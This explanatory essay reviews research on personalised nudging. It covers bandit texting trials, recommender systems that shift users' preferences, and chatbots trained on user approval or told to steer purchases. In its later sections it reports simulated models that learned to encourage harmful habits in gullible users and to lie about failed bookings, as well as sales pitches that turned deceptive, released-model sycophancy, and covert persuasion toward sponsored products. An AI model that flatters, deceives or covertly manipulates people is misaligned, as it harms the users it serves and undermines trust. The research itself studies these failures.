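Unlike REINFORCE, the DIAMANTE trial compared texts chosen by a learning system with texts picked at random. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*. Everyone got a weekly question about their mood, and one group got nothing else. A second group also got daily texts picked at random, some reporting the person's step count and some encouraging them to walk. For the third group, a bandit algorithm chose from the same texts and decided when to send them.

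According to the researchers' statistical model, daily steps rose by 606, or 19%, over the trial in the bandit group, compared with 59 in the group sent random texts and 136 in the group sent only the mood question. If these estimates are accurate, adapting the texts added nearly 550 steps a day, and sending them at random added nothing beyond the effect of the mood question.

That reading is probably too favourable. In the model, the bandit group started at 3,197 steps, against 3,698 for the group that got random texts. Adding the modelled gains puts them at 3,803 and 3,757 on the last day, so most of the bandit group's gain closed the initial gap. The starting difference was small enough to be chance, but people who happen to start low often drift back up without any help, which may account for some of the rise.

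The bandit group also got more texts. Sending no motivational text was one of the options, and random choice picked it 24% of the time, while the bandit picked it only 9% of the time. The bandit may simply have learned that sending a text works better than sending none. The researchers had also planned for 276 participants. Their model lets people differ in how much they walk but not in how quickly that changes, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

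PEARL, the Fitbit trial, was much larger. Lee and colleagues enrolled 13,463 users and analysed the 7,711 who met the criteria and had enough step data. One group got no messages, another got a random message each day, and a third got messages weighted towards the barriers to exercise they had reported in a survey. For the remaining users, the bandit chose from the same bank of messages.

After a month, the bandit group had gained 218 more steps a day than the group with random messages, from a starting average of about 5,600. After two months, when the researchers had planned their main comparison, the advantage had fallen to 147 steps and was no longer statistically significant. The bandit group was still 210 steps ahead of people who got no messages. Random messages had no clear effect in either month.

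The survey-based messages did no better than random ones, partly, it seems, because some of the advice assumed people had stairs or sidewalks nearby when they did not. A record of what people did after each message was more useful for choosing messages than behavioural theory or people's own answers about their difficulties.

It is less clear that the bandit learned what worked *on whom*. Compared with random choice, it sent 10% more messages about people's ability to exercise and 7% more messages later in the day. Lee and colleagues give the advantage of later messages as an example of what the system learned about the whole population. This resembles the version of the example in which A beats B in both groups. The system also used each person's age, weight and recent steps, so it may well have matched some messages to people too. But no group got the single best message at the single best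 time, so we can't tell how many of the 218 steps came from matching and how many from learning what worked across the population.

Learning can also fail to help. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) report a 60-day trial with 1,121 adults in which the reward was each participant's daily rating of their own mood. Symptoms of depression fell by 27% among people who received messages chosen by the learning system, 23% among those who received random messages, and 24% among those who received only the daily mood question. These differences could be due to chance. The system's messages did appear to work better than random ones for people with mild symptoms, but the researchers looked for this effect only after seeing the disappointing main result.

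They suggest that rating one's mood every day may be a treatment in itself, which would leave the messages little to add. They also suspect their own design was part of the problem, because each participant had a separate model that learned only from her replies. The software could choose among seven message options, one of which was to send nothing, and three times of day. That made 21 combinations to test in 60 days, so it could try each one fewer than three times on average. Pooling everyone's data would have made the system learn faster but fit each person less closely.

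### When a language model writes the suggestion

This kind of bandit can only choose from messages that someone has already written. A language model can write a new one for each person, and *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that saves electricity and hot water. The participants were 233 students living in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing, no more than one from each room. Once a week for five weeks, all of them got a report on their usage and how it compared with that of similar students. One group got the report as text, another as an image, and the third as an image with suggestions from a language model. The model had each student's profile, recent usage, earlier suggestions and any comments the student had made on them.

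Rooms in the language-model group used 0.56 kWh less electricity a day than those in the text group. They cut their earlier use by 32.4%, compared with 14.1% for the text group. The image made little difference by itself. The language-model group also used 3.6 litres less hot water a day than the text group, but this could be due to chance, and the difference from the image group was only one litre. Li and colleagues think people lose more comfort by taking shorter showers than by switching off lights.

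The electricity result is impressive for five messages, but it comes from 169 students who reported their own meter readings during one winter. Running the model cost about $8 per student but saved about $2 in utility bills, although prices for such models have since fallen.

The trial doesn't make clear how much learning contributed to the saving. The other students got no suggestions at all, so a printed list of good tips might have achieved much of it. Li and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of updating the messages from the effect of making them richer and more practical. The timing is weak evidence that the model's growing record of each student didn't matter much. The advantage over plain text grew from 8 percentage points after the first message to 18 after the second, then stayed about level while the record kept growing.

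*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) also reports an experiment, which compared bandits and language models over four weeks with 54 people, mostly university students. Each day the participants answered questions about their state of mind, wrote a few words about their day, and got a message encouraging them to exercise. The system chose at random among five ways of producing each message. Two used fixed templates, picked either at random or by a bandit. In two others, a language model wrote the message by itself, with or without the person's history. In the fifth, a bandit chose the general approach, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or comparing the person with others, and a language model then wrote the message.

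On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the randomly chosen templates 2.62 for helpfulness and the bandit's templates 2.76. They rated the language model's messages 3.79. Adding the person's history raised the rating to 3.89, and adding the bandit gave 3.79 again. The language model's messages therefore scored about a point higher than the templates, while the bandit's choices made no measurable difference. In interviews, participants, including one who had mentioned the death of a close relative, said they felt ignored when they had written something personal and got a stock reply.

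Bandits may still be useful despite these results. The study measured how participants rated messages, not whether they exercised more. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, the companion paper by Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), points out that the language model's messages were longer than the templates, which may have raised their ratings. It also reports no clear change in participants' motivation to exercise over the month. The bandit had fewer than two hundred ratings of its templates to learn from.

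The formula that Song and colleagues give for the bandit suggests a more basic problem. It estimates the reward of message type $a$ for a person in context $X$ as

$$X^{\top}\beta + D(a)^{\top}\gamma$$

The first term depends only on the person's state that day, and the second only on the type of message. When the system compares messages for one person, the first term is the same for every message, so the ranking never depends on the person. To match messages to people, the formula would need a term that combines the person's state with the type of message. In the example with A and B, the formula would give both messages 11% in both groups and so rank them equally. If the software followed the formula as printed, the experiment compared a language model with a bandit that could learn which type of message was most popular but could not personalise its choice.

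### How ordinary nudges compare

These effects can be compared with those of ordinary nudges. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than two hundred studies of ordinary nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked. When Maier and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the data to correct for this, their estimate fell to 0.04, and they could not rule out zero. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero.

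*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected all the trials, published or not, run by two American nudge units, which are teams that design and test nudges for government. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. Automatic enrolment in one American pension plan, which raised participation among new staff from 37% to 86%, therefore had an unusually large effect.

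PEARL's gain of 218 steps over random messages is about 0.11 standard deviations, which is less than the published average for ordinary nudges but more than the corrected one. The random messages had no detectable effect of their own. Their average effect could be near zero because most messages do nothing to anyone, or because they help some people and put off others, as A and B do. Personalisation can gain much only in the second case, and the average can't show which is true.

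Governments have made little use of learning so far. *Nudge Units and Data-driven Nudging*, a blog article published around 2021 by the German digitalisation institute bidt, cites a count of more than 200 nudge units worldwide but finds that policymakers seldom use data-driven nudges. It attributes this to a lack of computing infrastructure in developing countries and, more generally, to doubts about whether such nudging is ethical and legitimate. Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, founded in 2010, did add a data science group in 2017.

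bidt's most detailed example comes from Durham, North Carolina. In 2018 the city and several large employers emailed people maps of how to get from their own homes to work by bike, by bus or on foot, with estimates of the time and the money they would save on fuel. The emails also contained lines such as "Driving downtown is so 2017". Six months later, people who had received them were 12% more likely than others to use an alternative to driving. bidt treats data-driven nudging and hypernudging as the same thing, but nothing in its account suggests that the emails changed according to how people responded. They were personalised nudges that also gave people useful maps.

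### What learning adds to messaging

REINFORCE and the dormitory trial are evidence that well-made messages can change what people do. The best evidence that learning itself helps comes from PEARL's first month, when two large groups differed only in how the software chose from the same messages. The gain was real but modest, and it had shrunk by the second month. DIAMANTE also suggests a gain, but its data are much weaker, and the mental health trial found no overall benefit. None of these trials had a group that got the best single message, so it is still unknown how much a system gains by learning about individuals rather than people in general.

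Companies do not face the same limits. A participant in the mental health trial could give her model at most sixty days of data. In the example with A and B, four hundred trials of each message in each group would leave almost no doubt about which message works better in each group. An online shop with a million visitors a day could run all 1,600 trials in under three minutes.

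## When a system gains by changing what people want

The bandit algorithms in those trials chose suggestions to maximise only the next reward. Engineers can instead train a system to maximise its total reward over many rounds. That total depends partly on how earlier suggestions have affected the person, so the system can increase its reward by changing her.

### Two items and three days

Suppose a news app shows a woman one item a day for three days, either a local news report (N) or gossip about a celebrity she has barely heard of (M). She clicks a local news report with probability 0.5, however many she has seen. She clicks the first gossip item with probability 0.3 and each later one with probability 0.8.

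| What the app shows | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, N, N | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| N, M, M | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| M, M, M | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

A short-sighted system shows N on the first day because N gets 0.5 of a click and M gets 0.3, and it does the same on the next two days. A far-sighted system compares the three-day totals and shows M every day. It gives up 0.2 of a click on the first day and gains 0.3 on each of the others. Even over two days, M wins by 1.1 clicks to 1.0. Designers often make later rewards count for less, but M still wins if each day's clicks count for at least 46% as much as the previous day's.

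The system needs only records showing that people who have seen M once usually click it the next time. It doesn't need a concept of taste. The numbers would also be the same if M were a programme about jazz and she came to love jazz, or if she had always liked jazz but had never come across the programme. Clicks therefore don't show whether her taste changed or she found something she already liked, or whether she would welcome or regret a change.

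A short-sighted system can cause the same change by accident. If it shows M once while exploring, it will then compare 0.8 with 0.5 and keep showing M. But only the far-sighted system will give up clicks today to bring about the change.

### User tampering

A paper first circulated in 2021 gave this problem a name and a formal definition. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, start from a system's *policy*, the rule that determines what it recommends in each situation. They ask what policy the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect the user's later preferences. If the two policies differ in at least one situation, the system "exploits" user tampering. In symbols, there is some situation $s$ for which

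$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the actual policy and $\pi'$ the one from the imaginary world. In that world M would stay at 0.3, and the far-sighted system would learn to show N. It actually learns to show M, so it is tampering.

This definition is broader than the word "tampering" suggests. It applies regardless of whether anyone intended the change or the user minds it, so it covers the jazz programme as well as the gossip. It even covers the short-sighted system that showed M by accident, because that system then keeps showing M, whereas in the imaginary world it would go back to N. The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulation, since nobody can train the second policy on people whom recommendations don't affect.

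Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore used simulated users. Their recommender showed each user thirty articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began by clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever a user saw an article from the opposing side, she became more likely to click articles from her own side, up to a 75% chance. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward from each possible action.

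With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. After that, it could get more clicks on left-wing articles than it could have at the start. It tampered with the preferences of every kind of user except the centrist.

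The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation. They based it on studies of social media users, but say their version is greatly simplified. The experiment is good evidence that a standard algorithm will find a way to gain by changing people if one exists, but it doesn't show whether real readers can be polarised as easily as the simulated ones.

### Measuring a shift against a "safe" one

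If some changes are harmless, designers need a way to tell how far a system has pushed people beyond them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose choosing some "safe shifts", meaning changes in preferences that the designers trust, and measuring the distance from those. In simplified notation, the distance is

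$$D = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \big(v(x_t, u_t) - v(x_t, w_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item a person picks at time $t$, $u_t$ represents her preferences by then, after using the recommender, and $w_t$ represents the preferences she would have had after a safe shift. The function $v$ gives the item's value under either set of preferences, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance. For each item she picked, the measure takes its value under her actual preferences, subtracts its value under the preferences she would have had after a safe shift, and adds up the differences.

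In the news example, suppose we measure value by the probability of a click and treat the woman's original tastes as the safe ones. Three days of M are worth 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 by her changing tastes, a total of 1.9, but only 0.3 a day by her original tastes, a total of 0.9. The distance is therefore 1.0 for M, while for N it is zero. If the designers subtract the distance from the expected clicks, M scores 0.9 and N scores 1.5, so even a far-sighted system will show N.

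A person's original tastes are a crude standard, because tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues add a second standard, the preferences she would develop if the recommender showed her items at random. They call changes under random recommendations "natural preference shifts". But a random selection still depends on what is in the catalogue, so if nine tenths of it is gossip, a taste for gossip may count as natural.

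The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. A far-sighted recommender trained only on engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. But the items users picked under the far-sighted system were worth −0.08 when judged by the users' original preferences, compared with 1.99 under the short-sighted one. The researchers then trained another far-sighted system to increase the sum of engagement, the items' value under users' original preferences, and their value under users' "natural" preferences. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, and engagement fell to 5.28.

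This loss of engagement is about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but a company that depends on advertising would certainly notice it. The rise in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because they trained the second system to increase it. They acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a far-sighted system would gain by shifting preferences, and that real settings may differ.

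The short-sighted recommender in this simulation shifted preferences too, though less strongly. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, help to explain why. They represent a person's preferences and each item as arrows of length one, $p$ and $q$. The product $p^{\top}q$ measures how much she likes the item, from −1 to 1. After she sees it, her preferences become

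$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^{\top}q)\,q$$

so they move towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes, at a speed set by $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and her liking for an item starts at 0.3, showing it to her twenty times raises her liking to 0.9. A system can therefore earn high ratings by picking almost anything she mildly likes and repeating it, with no planning at all.

Dean and Morgenstern also work out how to mix items so that a person's preferences stay roughly where they began, if the catalogue is varied enough. Their model leaves out boredom, which would weaken the effect of repetition. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that making systems short-sighted would be enough to protect people's tastes.

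### Changes people would welcome

Keeping people's preferences fixed is not obviously good for them either. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, a short paper by Ashton and Franklin (2022), gives the example of one of its authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out on good food. A recipe service that taught him to enjoy them would help him. Someone else may enjoy a certain kind of film and wish she didn't. Ashton and Franklin call these preferences about one's own preferences *meta-preferences*, and argue that no solution to preference manipulation can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones without learning about people's meta-preferences.

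Carroll and colleagues' measure does have this limitation. If the mushroom recipes and the celebrity gossip produce the same numbers, they get the same penalty. But the researchers meant the measure to flag unfamiliar shifts for investigation, and never claimed that it could separate good shifts from bad ones. They accept that it will penalise some harmless shifts. The objection is therefore most serious when a company trains a system on the measure automatically, because nobody then checks whether the user wanted the change.

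As a remedy, Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask her permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show her what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let her correct it. People may care about the cause of a change as well as the result. For example, someone might be glad to discover opera through a friend but resent discovering it through a hidden sponsor.

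A further difficulty, which Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, is that a system could change a person's meta-preferences first and then get her sincere permission for everything else. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, so this may be hard, but they leave the question open. Asking her early, before the system has had much influence, would at least give a record to compare with her later answers.

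### What has happened on real feeds

All this work on recommenders relied on theory or simulated users. The best later experiment with real users took place on the social network X in 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study.

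Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed made opinions more conservative. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility towards the other side.

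Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

The worked example depends on lasting changes, and this is evidence that a feed can produce them. It is not evidence that X's algorithm promoted those posts because they would change people. The algorithm also increased engagement, so it may simply have shown whatever people were likely to react to. To find tampering, researchers would have to know how the algorithm would have behaved if its users' opinions could not have changed.

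Another field experiment comes closer to showing a system that learns from a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary campaign to promote social good on a platform. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from this, and the feed and people's engagement with the platform remained different after the campaign ended. The platform's staff caused the first change, and the algorithm made it last. The study also suggests that such campaigns could reveal tastes people already had, the same ambiguity as with the jazz programme.

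### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Developers can reward a chatbot for user approval, measured for instance by how often users click a thumbs-up button under its replies. Better answers can then raise the model's reward, but so can flattering or deceiving the person who clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users to see which of these behaviors it would learn.

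In one scenario, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, such as drug use, and approved of replies that gave it, so the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way and described those users in their background information as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice, even when the background information did not say that they were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original, presumably because such tests seldom include users like the few whom the trained model treats badly.

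Another scenario resembles items N and M more closely. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks in the first round, so more users went ahead and it received higher ratings in the second. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

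The researchers also tried to prevent the harm. In a scenario about booking tickets, the booking tool failed and the chatbot learned to lie and say it had worked. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

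Most of this harm required very little foresight. Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not clearly cause more harm than training over one or two, although Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to increase the harm. In the drug scenario, the model only had to find the people who already wanted the wrong thing, without changing what anyone wanted.

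In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared pairs of these texts, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. Harmful content became more common in nine out of ten comparisons with the untrained models, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. For instance, one model started to describe a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

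This study's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, the share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The "gain in sales" means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time instead of 50%.

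Real people reacted in much the same way to one of the trained models, choosing its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. It is less clear that the false claims persuaded them. In one case, a model misrepresented products more often after training but won hardly any more customers. El and Zou have reason to worry that training a model for approval makes it less truthful, but the deception may often be a by-product of more enthusiastic writing rather than what persuades customers.

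### Flattery in released products

The clearest case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began to roll out on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days later.

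The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users in a small trial liked it. Since several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. But the incident does show that a company that relies on users' approval both to train a model and to test it can miss the problem at both stages.

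Sycophancy extended beyond that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and others that newer versions have since replaced. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

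In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people humbler.

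If people prefer the flattering version, a developer who trains a model on ratings like these will get more flattery. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, but they did not train any models to test it.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They looked for conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, false beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the moderately or severely risky ones received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some people who had sent messages written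 by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The risk was also greater where users seemed vulnerable. That fits the simulation in which a model learned to single out gullible people, but vulnerable people may ask for this kind of reply more often. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. Training on approval has probably made at least one released chatbot more flattering to users in general, but the evidence that such training teaches a model to target vulnerable users still comes from simulation.

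OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people come to regret, because their regret would count against the chatbot. But it also makes the chatbot more like the far-sighted news app. If months of conversation have changed what a person considers good advice, she will rate the chatbot by her new standard.

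## How a chatbot steers a choice in conversation

Training on approval can teach a chatbot to flatter people, but a company can also steer them through the instructions it writes for the model. Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant for headphones. The assistant may first ask what matters most to her. It then picks a few products out of hundreds, ranks them and describes them, perhaps using what it remembers from earlier chats. It may finish by offering a next step, such as placing the order. An honest assistant has to do all this too, but a company that wants to sell a particular pair can instruct the assistant to favor it at any of these steps.

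### Which products it names

People look at the products a chatbot names. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied members of a consumer panel who let a company record their chatbot conversations and their browsing at twenty large online shops. The researchers looked at days when someone opened a product page at a shop where, according to the chatbot, she could buy a specific product. On 44% of those days, she viewed a product from the chatbot's answer. To see how often this would happen by coincidence, the researchers paired each answer with a similar one that a chatbot had given someone else about the same shop. Shoppers viewed a product from the other person's answer on only 1.5% of those days.

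About 2 in 100 chatbot answers that named a specific product were followed by a visit to its page within a day, compared with 1 in 5,000 in the same people's earlier weeks. Most of these visitors had not mentioned the product before the chatbot did, though some may already have been about to look for something like it. The data cover visits but not purchases. Iannelli and Ai, who work for the marketing-software company Scrunch AI, say a proper test would have an assistant choose at random among several suitable products.

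Shops can rarely see the chatbot's part in a customer's choice. After a chatbot recommended a product or shop, 89% of visits showed no sign of the chatbot's link, and more than half followed an ordinary web search.

### Which question it asks

A question can favour a product before the assistant has recommended anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers. Each chose between two products with scores out of ten on three features, and had hidden weights, adding up to 1, for how much she cared about each feature. A product within her budget was worth

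$$U = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \theta_j \frac{v_j}{10} - \frac{p - p_{\min}}{400}$$

where $\theta_j$ is her weight on feature $j$, $v_j$ is the product's score on it, $p$ is the price and $p_{\min}$ is the price of the cheaper product.

In one example, headphones A are priced at 103 and score 9 for sound quality, 4 for comfort and 6 for battery life. Headphones B are priced at 114 and score 4, 10 and 6 on the same features. "Sound quality" is this report's label for the first feature.

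| | Weights on sound, comfort and battery | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper 1 | 0.68, 0.22, 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Shopper 2 | 0.22, 0.68, 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 |

Suppose the maker of B pays the platform, and the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both shoppers truthfully answer comfort, and the recommender picks B for both. B is the better product for Shopper 2, but Shopper 1 cares most about sound and would have been better off with A. The assistant never asked her about sound. It asked about battery life, which is the same for both products and so couldn't help choose between them. If it had asked whether sound or comfort matters more, the two shoppers would have given different answers.

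In this set-up, the part of the system that makes the recommendation has no information about who has paid. Anyone who reads the conversation will find a sensible question, an honest answer and a recommendation that fits the answer.

In 40 test cases, Li compared three sets of instructions for the language model that wrote the questions. With neutral instructions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure was still 40% when Li told the model that the platform would profit from one product but that the model should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The sponsored product was the worse choice in 24 of the 40 cases, and the slanted questions made the recommender pick it in 12 more of those cases than the neutral questions did.

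Another language model then judged 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, although five left her noticeably worse off. But when it checked whether each question covered the real trade-off, it marked all 20 as failing. So an auditor can detect this kind of steering by checking what the questions leave out, even without knowing the shopper's preferences.

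The test shows that the technique can work, but not that any shop uses it. Li's shoppers answered only one question, whereas a real customer might add that she mostly cares about sound. The mild hint about profit was also not enough to bias the model's questions.

### How it orders and describes them

In the book experiment that opened this account, Salvi and colleagues tested the effects of order and wording by asking 2,012 readers to choose one book each from a catalogue of 5,495. About 400 people took part in each of five versions. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so a reader who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

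| Version | What the reader met | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A search page with sponsored books moved up | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | A chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to persuade readers to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
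| Concealed persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to persuade without readers noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Order alone had little effect. Readers of the search page chose sponsored books about as often as chance would predict, and the difference between the two placement versions could also be due to chance. Wording had a much larger effect. With neutral descriptions, 73.2% of the chatbot's users chose an unsponsored book, and persuasion cut this by 34.4 percentage points. Assuming persuasion put nobody off the sponsored books, it changed the choice of nearly half the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

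The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and often linked them to what the reader had said about herself. They also talked down the other books, whose descriptions were 55 percentage points more likely to include caveats and warnings and 42 points more likely to be flat and perfunctory. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare, so checking the chatbot's facts would have caught little of the steering.

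Caveats about the alternatives and dull descriptions of them were the best predictors that a reader would choose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation. The models also praised nearly every sponsored book, so the analysis can't show how much the praise contributed or whether the effect would last without it.

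Without instructions to persuade, the same models described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way. The experiment therefore measures what a shop could do, but not how often shops do it. The researchers used five leading models and found no significant differences between them, so the result didn't depend on one company's model.

The share of readers who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labelling, but this difference could be chance. Based on the published margins of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about 12 points to a very small increase. The researchers also ran the labelled version three weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little weaker. The instruction to hide the persuasion had a clearer effect. It made the models promote the sponsored books less forcefully, and they persuaded fewer readers, but still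 far more than placement did.

### Who noticed, and who kept the book

After choosing, readers said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. If they had, they also identified the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, with people who noticed nothing counted as zero. In the persuasion version, only 22.3% noticed anything, but those who did were usually right about which books were sponsored. The very low scores for the placement versions are less worrying, because those versions hardly steered readers at all.

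The score reached only 35.1% even when labels marked the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot argued. Some people may also have felt that promotion was not bias if the system announced it.

Salvi and colleagues offered each reader a dollar in place of the book to test how much readers valued their choices. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and these differences could be due to chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, since people would readily give up a book they had accepted only under pressure.

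A less flattering explanation is that the choice mattered little to most participants. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the last two decades, so a person whom the chatbot steered to another title probably still got a good book. Around two thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to their book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Most of them can't have cared very much which book they had, which would also have made them easy to steer. Someone choosing a laptop or a mortgage has more to lose from being steered and more reason to resist.

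The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, compared with 3.2 points for chat placement and 1.2 points for search, which may have been due to chance. A 5-point fall is small, but only about a third had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. That average also includes people with unsponsored books, who had less reason to reconsider. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

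Real shops could have stronger effects than this. The researchers sponsored books at random, whereas a seller would promote each book to the readers most likely to want it. The models adapted to each reader during the conversation but did not learn from one reader to the next which pitches worked, as a shop's model could. The effect could also weaken if people who use the same assistant every week grow suspicious of it.

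### Advertising in ChatGPT

Chatbot advertising has grown quickly since these experiments. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's annualized advertising revenue at $1 billion by the end of August 2026, and described ChatGPT as a place where "decisions take shape". By October the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, up from 20,000 in late August. The ads appear on the free and low-cost plans. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined the audience of these plans in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

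According to EconoTimes, the software chooses an ad by turning the conversation into search queries and looking for matches, and a language model also reads the chat and nominates candidates. Osmundson (2026) adds in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction. A woman who mentions a bad back and asks about office chairs ten minutes later could therefore get an ad that fits both remarks.

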